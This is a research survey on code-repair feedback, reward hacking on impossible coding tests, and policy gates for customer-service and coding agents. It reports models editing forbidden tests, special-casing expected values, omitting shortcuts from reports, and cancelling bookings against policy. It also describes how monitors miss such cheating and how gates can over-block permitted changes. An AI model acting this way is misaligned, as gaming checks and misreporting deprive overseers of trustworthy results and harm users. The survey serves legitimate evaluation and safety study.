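The diagnosis helped mainly the local models, which the averages don't show. By the figures in the table, it added about 8 points for the local models and less than 1 for the API models. The failing scenario added about 3 points for each group. For the API models, this cut the share of failed repairs from about 10% to 7%, a sizable reduction given how few failures remained.

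All three kinds of feedback state the requirement, so the experiment doesn't measure how much stating it helps on its own. The requirement may well be the most useful part of the feedback, because the models that wrote the programs had never been told about crashes. A capable model that knows the process can stop at any point can work out that related writes belong in one transaction.

For ordinary bugs, the task description already states what the program should do, so the closest equivalent to giving the requirement alone is telling the model that its code is wrong. *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) distinguished this kind of message from feedback that includes test results. In *FeedbackEval* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025), five models repaired 53.1% of faulty programs when told only that the code was wrong, and 57.9% when they also saw the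 test results. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of this experiment and found that test results added 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 4.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These gains are close to what the failing crash scenario added. In Verma's experiments with smaller models, test output added between 0 and 2.6 points, and none of the differences were significant.

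A static analysis report can also make repair less successful. In *FeedbackEval*, models that received a Pylint report repaired 49.2% of the programs, fewer than when they received only the verdict. Lalonde and colleagues found the same order for both of their models. Most of Pylint's alerts probably had nothing to do with the failed tests. Mahmud and colleagues wrote their static checks for crash faults, which may be why their diagnosis helped.

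More detail isn't always better either. In *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, Adnan and Kuhn (2026) tested models on programming tasks that five rounds of repair had failed to solve. They recorded the values of the program's variables during failed tests and added them to the code as comments. On one benchmark, models solved 299 of 1,014 such tasks when given the values from one failed test, but only 261 when given those from all failed tests. (The abstract gives a lower figure for one test, 26.7%, or about 271 tasks.) The values didn't help on competition problems, possibly because the program's whole approach was wrong and the values only showed it running as written.

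The accuracy of an explanation seems to matter more than its length. *FeedbackEval* had the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, write advice with and without seeing a correct solution. The advice led to repairs in 62.9% of cases when the model had seen the solution, but only 48.8% when it hadn't, a lower rate than with the verdict alone. Olausson and colleagues also found that explanations from a stronger model improved a weaker model's repairs at every budget they tested.

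## Coding tasks whose tests no honest solution can pass

The crash tests were hard to pass without making the program safe, because the harness stopped each program at many points. An ordinary unit test tries only a few inputs, and when it fails, the error message usually gives the expected value. A model can use this information to correct its method, or it can write a program that returns the expected value for the tested input only. Suppose the task is to add a delivery fee of 5 to a price:

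```
test              assert total(20) == 25

general solution  def total(price): return price + 5

special case      def total(price):
                      if price == 20: return 25
                      return 0
```

Both functions pass, so the loop releases whichever one the model writes first, even though the second gives the wrong total for every other price.

If the test mistakenly expects 26, the loop rejects the correct function in every round. It accepts only a function that contradicts the task, such as one that returns 26 for a price of 20 and the right total for every other price. A model that notices the mistake and writes this function anyway passes the check but does not do the task as specified. Silenced alerts and overcompliance can have similar results without any intent to game the check.

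### Measuring the choice between test and task

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built a benchmark, *ImpossibleBench*, from such conflicts. They had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests of existing programming tasks in two ways. A one-off change replaces the expected value in a single test, like the 26 in the example. A conflicting change keeps the original test and adds a copy that expects a different value, so no ordinary function can pass both. They instruct the model being tested to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is wrong. A pass therefore shows that the model favored the tests over its instructions, and they call the pass rate on these tasks the cheating rate.

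One set of tasks contains 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, each requiring a single function. The other contains 349 tasks from SWE-bench, which involve repairing real open-source projects with many files. Every task has a one-off and a conflicting version. For SWE-bench, the researchers discarded altered tests that passed with the project's real repair or with no repair. They had no reference solutions for LiveCodeBench, so an honest program may still pass a few of its altered tests.

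Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, with feedback on failed tests after each attempt. On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated on 76%, Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 on 48% and o3 on 39%. On the conflicting versions, GPT-5 cheated on 54%, Opus 4.1 on 50% and o3 on 49%. Cheating was much rarer on LiveCodeBench, where GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of the one-off tasks.

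The Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, although the prompt forbade it. GPT-5 and o3 also wrote special cases, changed how their programs compared values, or made a function return different answers on successive calls.

### Retries, test access and instructions

Zhong and colleagues measured the effect of the loop by comparing a single submission with several. Averaged over the models, retries with feedback raised the pass rate on unaltered SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on the conflicting versions from 33% to 38%. Most of the cheating therefore didn't depend on retries. It may still have depended on test results, because the models could run commands, probably including the tests, before submitting.

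*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026), a study of newer models, suggests that reading the test is often enough to prompt cheating. It examined 55 cases in which Claude models cheated on altered LiveCodeBench tasks, and in 16 of them the model wrote the special case before running any test. The number of consecutive failed test runs also didn't distinguish attempts that ended in cheating from the others. Zhong and colleagues likewise found no sign that models cheat because a task is too hard. The models cheated more often on the impossible versions of easy tasks, perhaps because even a shortcut requires some understanding of the project.

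When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the unaltered tasks. Making the tests read-only instead restored most of the lost performance and made edits to the tests useless. This helped most with Opus 4.1, which relied on such edits, but models could still write special cases into the program itself.

The researchers also varied the prompt and gave the models a way to stop:

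| Change | Model | Conflicting tasks from | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest prompt instead of the loosest | GPT-5 | LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| Strict prompt instead of a looser one | GPT-5 | SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| Strict prompt instead of a looser one | Claude Opus 4.1 | SWE-bench | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and call for a human | GPT-5 | SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |
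| Option to stop and call for a human | o3 | SWE-bench | 49% | 12% |

The loosest prompt asks the model to follow the specification and pass all tests. On an impossible task the model can't do both, so a model that passes the tests is partly doing what it was told. But GPT-5 and o3 cheated on more than 85% of the LiveCodeBench tasks even when the prompt no longer mentioned passing the tests. The strictest prompt, which the main results use, tells the model to stop if a test is flawed and not to tailor the code to it, and o3 still cheated 33% of the time.

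With the option to stop, a model that finds an error in the task can submit a fixed phrase that ends the run and asks for human help, instead of having to cheat or keep failing until the budget runs out. The option had much less effect on Opus 4.1 than on the OpenAI models, but it lowered performance on unaltered tasks only slightly. Lunghi and colleagues propose that a model should be able to justify flagged code from the task description, which would serve a similar purpose but is untested.

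### Newer models

These rates describe models from 2025. Ghosh tested three newer Claude models on the LiveCodeBench tasks, giving them tools and three submissions. Anthropic has also tested its models on its own impossible coding problems. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, and an AllThings.How article about Claude Opus 4.7 report those results.

| Model | Impossible tasks | Cheating, usual prompt | Cheating, prompt that forbids it |
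|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's | 37.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic's | 45% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | LiveCodeBench, one-off | 3.3% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | LiveCodeBench, one-off | 37% | 1.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | LiveCodeBench, one-off | 5.6% | not tested |

The percentages for Anthropic's problems are all multiples of 2.5, which would fit 40 attempts per setting. If so, 45% and 37.5% differ by only three attempts, which could easily be chance. The LiveCodeBench rates aren't directly comparable with GPT-5's 2.9%, because the two studies used different tools and numbers of submissions. Ghosh's results do show that a model's general ability is a poor guide to how much it cheats, since Sonnet 5.5 cheated far more than the smaller Haiku and the larger Opus. None of the three models passed a conflicting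 task.

The figures for Sonnet 5.5 come from 60 tasks that Ghosh ran with a base prompt and with several versions that each added one sentence. With the base prompt, the model cheated on 22 tasks. It cheated on eight when told that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, six when told of a human review, six when told only that the session was recorded, and one when told "Do not special-case tests to make them pass." Sonnet passed 28 or 29 of 30 unaltered tasks under every prompt, so the added sentences did not greatly reduce its honest performance, though they may have reduced it slightly.

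Ghosh also asked the models for a final report after each run. In all 55 runs where they cheated, the models named the special case in the report, so they hadn't simply misread the task. Without this request, Sonnet and Opus had not mentioned the special case in any of their 52 cheating runs. A loop that returned only the test verdict would have recorded all of these runs as ordinary successes.

A simple automatic check can detect some of these shortcuts. Ghosh's program searched solutions for values copied from the tests and found 20 of 44 special cases without flagging any of 202 honest passes. It missed special cases that didn't use a copied value, such as a rule that fitted the faulty test. A language model that read the full record caught all 55 cases and flagged five honest passes, three of which contained real special-casing. Cheating seems harder to detect in larger projects. In Zhong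 and colleagues' experiments, model monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. A monitor missed one case in which Opus 4.1 presented the behavior required by the faulty test as backward compatibility.

When several agents work together, the verdict on one program can also influence the next. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test and told them not to cheat on it. Working alone, 7% of agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. When the prompt added that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who didn't get that sentence. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% of agents cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 instead reported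 the faulty test in all 84 such cases.

### When an honest solution exists

Impossible tasks, such as those in *ImpossibleBench*, measure what a model does when the test and the instructions conflict, not how often models game ordinary loops, where an honest solution can pass. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) examines whether models take shortcuts even when they could solve the task honestly.

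Retries show why the difference matters. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 tasks have faulty tests and that Zhong and colleagues' averages apply. Retries then add 27 passes on the 900 sound tasks and raise the number of cheating cases on the faulty ones from 33 to 38. Some of the 27 may be shortcuts too, because Zhong and colleagues also found cheating on unaltered tasks. Faulty tests do occur in practice. One of Ghosh's supposedly sound tasks had a test that contradicted its description, and this task produced the three special cases among the honest passes.

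Models also take shortcuts on solvable tasks, although the rates vary widely. *SpecBench* (2026) gives agents long programming tasks with visible tests, then runs tests the agents haven't seen. Strong and weak models pass nearly all the visible tests, but even the strongest do worse on the unseen ones, and weak models do much worse. Honest mistakes probably account for part of this gap, since a program can fail an unseen test even if the agent didn't try to game the visible ones.

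Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool, found that Claude Opus 4.8 passed 91% of a benchmark's tasks in the standard test environment and 82% in a stricter one. Cursor attributes such gaps to reward hacking, its term for earning a score through an unintended route. It says the standard score for one of its own models reflected both coding ability and access to known fixes.

Cheating depends on the opportunity a task offers as well as on the model. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined records of agents whose work included writing training data and measuring the results on a benchmark. Its automatic review flagged most runs on BFCL, a benchmark of software tool use, for cheating, but no agent cheated on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems. The two models that cheated most, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, nearly always did so through the feedback loop itself. They ran the evaluation, read which test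 items had failed, wrote training examples to cover those items and ran the evaluation again.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports how often models obtained answers or hidden tests from outside the task during training. On a large group of coding tasks, Mythos 5.1 earned a reward this way in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. Recent models attempted it far more often, in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes on the tasks they shared. These figures cover a different shortcut from special-casing a test. The card also lists impossible tasks among the possible blind spots of Anthropic's main behavioral audit.

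### Checks as training rewards

In reinforcement learning, a check's result can serve as a reward, so a model that passes by a shortcut can learn to use it on later tasks. One precaution is to use programs to check only what they can check reliably. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, turn only surface requirements, such as length, counts, required phrases and format, into executable checks. A language model scores the rest, once against a list of criteria written for the prompt and once for overall quality. With each score between 0 and 1, the reward is (criteria + checks + α × overall) / (2 + α), where α is the weight of the overall score. Weng and colleagues lower α during training. A reply that passes every check but scores zero on everything else earns a third of the full reward when α is 1, and would earn half if α reached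 0. Training with this reward raised Qwen3-4B's average on five benchmarks from 51.4 to 60.1, but that doesn't show whether the model also learned to exploit the scoring.

A flawed reward can affect behavior outside the task that contained it. Some of Anthropic's training tasks showed a login screen but supplied no password, and the reward favored models that guessed one. When Anthropic tested its models on other computer tasks with a login screen, all of them tried to get in without valid credentials every time. To study this effect, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, trained a large Claude model in 80 environments (training setups that supply tasks and score the results) that they knew to be open to cheating. The model learned to cheat, and in simulated security tests it also attacked off-limits systems to get the answers, which the model from before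 this training never did. The trained model appeared well behaved in tests without an obvious grader, so the problem was hard to detect with ordinary behavioral evaluations.

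## Policy checks on an airline booking agent

The loops described so far check a program before anyone relies on it. A customer-service agent works on live data, so its mistakes take effect as soon as it calls a tool (a function that looks up or changes a record). Its checks therefore have to run before the tool call and block any call that fails them.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested such gates on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. A second language model plays a customer who wants to book, change or cancel a flight. The agent has a written company policy and tools that read and change the airline's database. The benchmark then compares the final database with the correct one.

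The tools check little more than whether a request is well formed. If the agent asks to cancel an existing reservation, the tool cancels it and reports success, even if the policy forbids the cancellation. Reddy and colleagues call this a silent policy violation. With gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, 78% of the failures they observed left the database in the wrong state without any error message. Some of these may not have been policy violations, since booking the wrong flight doesn't raise an error either. In both cases, an operator has no reason to run the task again.

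### A gate in front of the tools

A gate in this study is a function of three inputs:

g(tool name, arguments, database state) → allow or reject

The gate reads the database but changes nothing and uses no model. If it rejects a tool call, the agent receives the reason in place of the tool's result. If the gate crashes, the system lets the call through.

The most important gate covers cancellations. Reddy and colleagues say that it checks fare, timing, insurance and flights already taken. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, built a similar gate for the same benchmark and list the grounds for cancelling. Together, the two descriptions give roughly this rule:

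```
gate(tool, arguments, database):
    if tool is not cancel_reservation: allow
    r = database.reservations[arguments.reservation_id]

    if the customer has already taken a flight in r: reject
    if the customer booked r within the last 24 hours: allow
    if the airline cancelled a flight in r: allow
    if r is in business class: allow
    if r includes travel insurance: allow
    otherwise: reject, and list the four grounds for cancelling
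```

Zhang and colleagues removed the condition about flights already taken, because some of the benchmark's own reference solutions contradict it.

They also describe a blocked cancellation. A customer asks to cancel a reservation that meets none of the four grounds, and confirms the request when the agent asks. The agent calls the cancellation tool, and the gate returns an error that names the rule and lists the grounds. The agent then drops the cancellation and explains why none of the grounds applies. The reservation stays as it was, and the benchmark counts the task as solved.

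The gate relies on the record, so a customer can't get past it with a false story. In task 48, according to SASY's *Tau2 Airline Benchmark*, the customer claims to have booked that morning, but the database shows a booking from 13 days earlier. In Reddy and colleagues' tests with gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4.1, agents with gates solved this task in all 16 runs, while agents without gates solved it in at most one of 16.

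### Success with and without gates

The main experiment used four gates, which covered cancellations, baggage, the number of passengers, and changes to records that the agent hadn't read. A gate "fires" when it rejects a call.

| Agent and tasks | Without gates | With gates |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, 5 trials per task | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Tasks where a gate fired (26) | 13.8% | 33.1% |
| Tasks where no gate fired (24) | 46.7% | 51.7% |
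| gpt-4o-mini, 15 new trials per task | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| gpt-5.2, 5 trials per task | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| Tasks where a gate fired (18) | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Tasks where no gate fired (32) | 76.9% | 74.4% |

For gpt-4o-mini, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 4 to 21 percentage points. The 15 new trials used different random seeds, so the gain is unlikely to be due to a lucky set of seeds, but they used the same 50 tasks. On eight tasks chosen because they invite violations, the gain was 30 points, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the mix of tasks.

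The gates produced 31 additional successes in 250 runs, 25 of them on tasks where a gate fired. These 25 account for 10 points of the 12.4-point gain, and the rest could easily be chance. The result for gpt-5.2 follows the same pattern but is less certain, because its confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points and the researchers didn't repeat the experiment.

Gates helped even more with consistency. Without them, gpt-4o-mini solved 4 of the 50 tasks (8%) in all five trials. With them, it solved 13 (26%). An agent that wrongly cancels a reservation in two of the five trials fails this measure, even though it averages 60% on the task. A gate always returns the same result for the same call and record, so it can help an agent succeed regularly on tasks it would otherwise solve only occasionally.

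How much a gate helps depends on how often the agent attempts something forbidden. Zhang and colleagues' gate raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39% to 54%. The success rate of the smaller Qwen3.6-35B rose from 73.0% to 75.5%, which isn't significant. Without the gate, 24% of the larger model's runs contained a change that the rules could have caught, compared with 3.5% of the smaller model's. The smaller model's typical mistake was to get a flight, payment or passenger detail wrong in a change that the policy allowed.

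Zhang and colleagues also tried a softer version, which returned a warning but let the call through if the agent sent it again. The agent received 30 warnings and repeated the call nine times. Eight of the repeated calls broke a rule. In one case, the agent acknowledged that the reservation didn't qualify and cancelled it anyway "as a goodwill gesture".

### Refusing requests and completing them

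In 24 of the 50 airline tasks, the correct outcome is an unchanged database. An agent that never changed anything would be correct in 48% of tasks, more than the 42% gpt-4o-mini achieved with gates. So a higher success rate may only mean that the agent makes fewer changes.

In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) tested gates that their software generates from the written policy. With these gates, Llama-3.3-70B's success rate rose from 22.8% to 46.8%, and the number of changes it made to the database over 250 runs fell from 413 to 28. The gates prevented a lot of damage, but they can hardly have helped the agent complete many changes.

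Reddy and colleagues don't report the two kinds of task separately. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, do so for GPT-5.4 and several kinds of check:

| Check on the agent | Success when it must refuse | Success when it must make a change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 43.3% |
| ToolGuard (fixed code) | 96.9% | 21.2% |
| PolicyGuard (a model reads the conversation) | 100% | 44.2% |
| PolicyGuide (a model supplies the next step) | 97.9% | 58.7% |

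ToolGuard is the closest of these to Reddy and colleagues' gates. It made refusals more reliable but halved success on tasks that required a change, so overall success fell from 64.0% to 57.5%. Gates don't always have this effect, and gpt-5.2's 71.6% is well above what an agent could reach by refusing everything. But when installing a gate, it's worth measuring success separately on tasks that require a refusal and tasks that require a change.

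### Auditing each gate

Reddy and colleagues compared every rejected call with the benchmark's reference solution. They counted a rejection as correct if the reference solution doesn't make the call. The audit pooled several runs and included a fifth gate that they left out of the main experiment. The last column shows how success changed when they removed one of the five gates.

| What the gate blocks | Rejections | Correct | Precision | Success without it |
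|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellations that don't qualify | 161 | 161 | 100% | −2 points |
| Changes to records the agent hasn't read | 90 | 70 | 78% | +3 points |
| Baggage changes that break the allowance rules | 42 | 2 | 5% | +3 points |
| Forbidden changes to basic-economy bookings | 18 | 15 | 83% | +6 points |
| Changes to the number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 100% | +4 points |

The baggage gate was wrong in 40 of 42 cases. It applies a fixed rule, so it makes the same error each time it checks the same case. The gate was one of four in the main experiment, so a corrected version might have produced a larger gain.

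Some of the 20 errors in the second row may not be errors. The reference solution might make the same change after reading the record, in which case the gate correctly stopped an agent that had not read it. Zhang and colleagues found a similar case in which the reference solution upgrades a basic-economy ticket and then changes the flight. Their agent tried to change the flight first, and the gate correctly blocked the change.

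Reddy and colleagues conclude that the cancellation gate accounts for almost the entire gain. The gate's precision supports this, but the last column supports it only weakly. Removing the gate lowered success by 2 points, far less than the total gain of 12.4. Removing the passenger gate raised success by 4 points, although all nine of its rejections were correct. Differences of this size may be mostly noise, and the researchers give no confidence intervals for them.

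The audit also covers only rejected calls, so it doesn't measure recall. Zhang and colleagues estimated recall by applying their rules to 200 recorded conversations in which gpt-4.1-mini was the agent. In 41 of these, the agent's only wrong changes were ones it shouldn't have made at all. The rules flagged 28 of the 41, a recall of 68%.

Audits matter even more when a language model writes the rules. Yu and colleagues had a model extract rules from the airline and retail policies. Automatic tests found structural defects in 37% of the proposed airline rules and 13% of the retail ones. One rule required the agent to identify the customer before using any tool, including the two tools that identify customers. Enforcing it as written would have blocked every retail conversation from the start.

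Other faulty rules are well formed but have the wrong meaning. To find them, Yu and colleagues apply each rule to old conversations that ended successfully and count how many tool calls it would have blocked. A telephone company's policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The model turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue. The rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests (95.9%) in successful conversations. This test requires no model calls, but a rule that blocks too little would pass it.

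### Loops, regressions and the retail test

An agent may still fail to find another solution after a correct rejection. In task 39, the gate repeatedly rejected gpt-4o-mini's attempts, and the model failed all five trials without finding a plan that complied with the policy. Each rejection still kept a forbidden change out of the database.

Gates also made some tasks worse. With gpt-5.2, success fell on three of the tasks that had rejections. Reddy and colleagues attribute these losses to the gates and warn that a set of gates tuned on one model may block too much for another. They didn't test whether stating the rules more forcefully in the prompt would work equally well, and they didn't separate the effect of the block from that of the explanation returned with it.

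As a control, they added gates to eight tasks from the benchmark's retail domain, where the tools themselves enforce many of the rules. For example, the cancellation tool returns an error unless the order is still pending. Successful runs fell from 40 to 37 out of 64, which could be chance. Much of the drop came from a programming error that made a gate block corrected requests the tool would have accepted.

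Retail agents still break rules that the tools don't enforce. Yu and colleagues found violations in 30.8% of the changes that an unguarded agent made, and gates reduced this to 6.9%. The gates mostly rejected changes that the customer hadn't confirmed. If one confirmation may cover several changes, the violation rates are 13.6% without gates and 5.3% with them. Task success stayed about the same, at 52.4% without gates and 50.2% with them. The benchmark counted 52 unguarded runs as successes even though they contained a violation, because a missing confirmation doesn't show in the final database.

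### Rule systems and their feedback

Developers could write rules of this kind before these studies. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduced a small language in which every rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. Their example concerns bank transfers:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not", so the agent must ask the user before it sends money to anyone outside the family. A rule can also stop the agent, run a prescribed action, or have the model reconsider its plan. The rules prevented over 90% of unsafe runs by agents that execute code. Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 write rules for household robots. These had a precision of 96% but a recall of 71%, so they missed more than a quarter of the hazards.

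AgentSpec leaves the agent to find its own way after a block. Three systems from 2026 give it more help.

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the agent make a plan before it calls any tool. The plan is a graph with branches, and a theorem prover checks every path against the policy. If a cancellation plan checks the 24-hour limit but not whether the customer has already taken a flight, the prover rejects it, and the model gets up to eight more attempts. While the agent works, a monitor checks each tool call. If the monitor blocks one, the agent can consult the remaining steps of the plan.

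With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56% for AgentSpec, the next best method. Soteria also cost more, about 80 cents per task compared with 34. He and colleagues report no violations, but the monitor enforces the same rules that define a violation, so this result was predictable, like the analyzer gate's 0% in the experiment on repeated editing. They also corrected and added rules while auditing the results.

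**PolicyGuide** addresses steps that come before any change to the database. In telephone support, an agent has to diagnose a fault, instruct the customer and then verify the repair. A gate on database changes may never run in such a conversation. Kang and colleagues turn the policy into a workflow graph. After each customer message, a separate model works out how far the conversation has progressed and gives the agent the first unfinished step.

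Across the airline, retail and telecom domains, the average share of tasks that GPT-5.4 solved in all four trials rose from 42% to 62%. Most of the gain came from telecom, where the share rose from 19% to 61%. Putting the graph in the agent's own prompt, without the separate model, didn't help with tasks that required a change. The guidance costs about 40 cents per conversation. It is only advisory, because an agent can get a blocked call through by immediately repeating it.

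**Sapien** writes a policy for each task, because the right actions for a general assistant depend on the request. If a user asks the assistant to pay an invoice from Acme, the policy might require it to read the invoices first, then pay only Acme, and only an amount listed in the invoices. When Sapien blocks a call, it sends the agent the name of the argument that failed and the rule's code.

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, found that this feedback worked well on long tasks, where agents resolved 84% of blocks within one retry. On short tasks, only 17 of 54 blocked calls (31%) led to a call the policy allowed. Most of the blocks on short tasks stopped the action the task required, so the agent had no alternative. If the generated policy is wrong in such a case, explaining the rule clearly doesn't help.

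### Rules that recorded state can't decide

Reddy and colleagues require rules that a program can check using the proposed call and the database. They exclude policies that depend on resolving an ambiguity, interpreting the law or exercising human judgment. Even the cancellation rule meets this requirement only partly. The database shows whether a reservation includes insurance, but the insurance covers only certain reasons for cancelling, and the customer gives the reason in conversation.

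Confirmation is another example. Yu and colleagues' gate tracks whether the customer has agreed to a change. The policy also requires the agent to list the details before asking, but the gate can't check whether the agent's message did so.

A call can also satisfy every rule and still not be what the customer wanted. In the telecom domain, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B made changes outside the reference solution in 54% of 114 conversations, most often by switching on roaming. All these changes were permitted, so a gate based on the account's state would not have rejected any of them. A gate also can't make an agent take a step it has left out.

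Rules about the meaning of a text cause similar difficulties. A program can restrict an email to one recipient but can't reliably tell whether the email summarizes a document correctly. When Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent, Sapien's policies ruled out 93% to 95% of attacks on the short tasks. More than 80% of the remaining attacks depended on a question of meaning.

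For such rules, some systems add a model that reads the conversation. *PolicyGuard* (2026), an earlier system by Kang and colleagues, has a model review each proposed change against the whole dialogue. If it blocks the change, it returns an error that explains how to correct the problem. *Think Before You Act* (2026) uses program code to check dates, amounts and other recorded facts, and a separate model to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether the customer asked for the change. The agent gets at most two chances to revise a flagged call, and the system then carries out its next proposal without another check. The share of airline tasks solved in all three trials rose for four of the six agents tested and fell for the other two.

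## Denials with and without an explanation

When the gates in front of the airline tools blocked a call, they also returned a reason, and Reddy and colleagues didn't measure how much the reason contributed. The paper on ActPlane, a 2026 system that enforces project rules on coding agents, compares the same checks with and without an explanation. Explanations helped a great deal by the paper's measure, but that measure favors explanations.

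### From written rules to checks in the operating system

Software projects often give coding agents written rules, such as "run tests before committing". ActPlane surveyed these rules in 64 projects and found that 83% concern actions a machine can observe. About 16% depend on the order of events or the flow of data, so a check must track what happened earlier. A program also needs knowledge of the project to check most rules. "Run tests" doesn't specify which command runs the tests, which files count as code, or whether a test run before the latest edit is good enough.

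ActPlane covers the 607 rules that an operating system can enforce, 45% of the total, and leaves rules about the content of files to static analyzers. A language model reads each rule along with the project and writes a precise version. For a project in the programming language Go, the rule about tests becomes roughly this:

```
when      the agent runs "git commit"
stop it   unless "go test" has succeeded since the last change to a .go file
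reason    the tests must pass first; run "go test"
```

ActPlane runs its checks in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every file access, program start and network connection. A check on the agent's request examines only the command, so it can miss later effects. ActPlane tracks data by labeling programs and files. For example, a program that reads a file of passwords gets a label, which spreads to the files it writes and the programs it starts. A rule can then block any labeled program from connecting to an outside server.

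A rule can respond to a violation by blocking the operation, killing the program that attempted it, or letting the operation proceed and notifying the agent. In each case the agent receives the reason and, where possible, a way to comply.

GPT-5.5 translated all 607 rules for about 3 cents each, and only two needed a second attempt before they compiled. Most of the errors in the tests came from rules that compiled but were too broad or too narrow.

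### The same checks with and without a reason

The developers chose 38 rules from 15 projects and had GPT-5.5 produce five action sequences for each, 190 in total. Two of the five obey the rule but come close to breaking it, and three break it. The test system replayed each sequence and then let an agent running Qwen3.6-27B continue for up to five more steps. The agent received ActPlane's explanation in one version of the test and only a generic denial in the other.

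| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Violations detected, out of 114 | 86 (75.4%) | 88 (77.2%) |
| Detected violations that led to compliance | 27 (31.4%) | 86 (97.7%) |
| Compliant sequences handled wrongly, out of 76 | 1 | 18 |
| All sequences handled correctly, out of 190 | 102 (53.7%) | 144 (75.8%) |

The detection rate is the share of violations on which a check fired. The recovery rate, in the second row, is the share of detected violations after which the agent complied. The detection rate hardly changed, so almost the entire gain came from the agent complying more often after a check fired.

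A language model judged whether the agent had complied, using instructions that were looser than the definition. Under these instructions, a violation counts as correctly handled if the agent learns of it and may try to comply, even if the agent never finishes the task or the system shuts it down at once. A message that names the broken rule meets much of this standard by itself, but a generic denial doesn't. The 97.7% is therefore closer to the share of agents that learned which rule they had broken than to the share that then complied.

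The judge was also the same model as the agent. The developers reviewed the judgments it had marked as doubtful and 50 random ones, and agreed with all of them. When DeepSeek-Pro V4 served as both agent and judge, ActPlane with explanations handled 77.4% of the sequences correctly, so the result doesn't depend on one model, though both judges followed the same instructions.

The recovery rate without explanations may be low partly because some clauses only notify the agent, and a notification without text gives it little or nothing to act on. Across the 607 translated rules, 66% of the clauses only notify. If the 38 test rules had a similar mix, part of the comparison was between a message and almost no message, and the recovery rate after an unexplained block might be higher than 31.4%.

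### When the explanation is wrong

With explanations, the number of compliant sequences that ActPlane handled wrongly rose from 1 to 18, or from 1% to 24%. The developers attribute 17 of the 18 to rules that were too broad. Broad rules don't explain the increase, because the version without explanations used the same engine and should have had much the same rules. The judge had to count any block or warning on a compliant sequence as an error, whether or not it included a reason. The notifications are again the most likely cause, since they can mislead an agent only if they contain text.

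A clear message makes a mistaken rule more harmful, because the agent has a specific instruction to follow. Lunghi and colleagues observed the same problem in code generation, where models followed alerts that contradicted the task.

The 24% probably overstates the problem in ordinary work, because the test deliberately used compliant sequences that resembled violations. But 60% of the test sequences were violations. Real agents presumably break rules less often, which would lower the share of interventions that are correct.

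Rules can also be too narrow. The developers showed the translating model the 28 violations that ActPlane had failed to handle and let it revise each rule once. The revised rules handled 26. The test was lenient because the model had already seen the sequences. The developers also reran only these violations, so the result doesn't show whether the wider rules cause more false alarms.

On 21 complete coding tasks from a public benchmark, ActPlane raised scores by 9.9 points for following the user's request, 9.7 for implementation and testing, and only 2.8 for compliance. A separate agent wrote the rules and adjusted them 110 times during the work, so the gains can't be credited to the explanations alone.

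### Smaller effects in other experiments

Explanations helped much less in customer service. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) checked the tool calls of five Qwen models on the airline, retail and telecom tasks of τ²-bench. After a denial, the agent was told either only that the call had not run, or which rule it had broken, with a hint such as to ask the customer for confirmation. With the rule and hint, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719, partly because agents repeated the same call less often. The share of denied actions that the agent later carried out properly rose from 5.5% to 9.1%.

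This measure is much stricter than ActPlane's. An action counts as recovered only if the agent meets the missing requirement and then completes the action. If the policy forbids a cancellation outright, giving up is the right response, but it doesn't count as a recovery. The 9.1% therefore understates how often agents responded well, and ActPlane's 97.7% overstates it.

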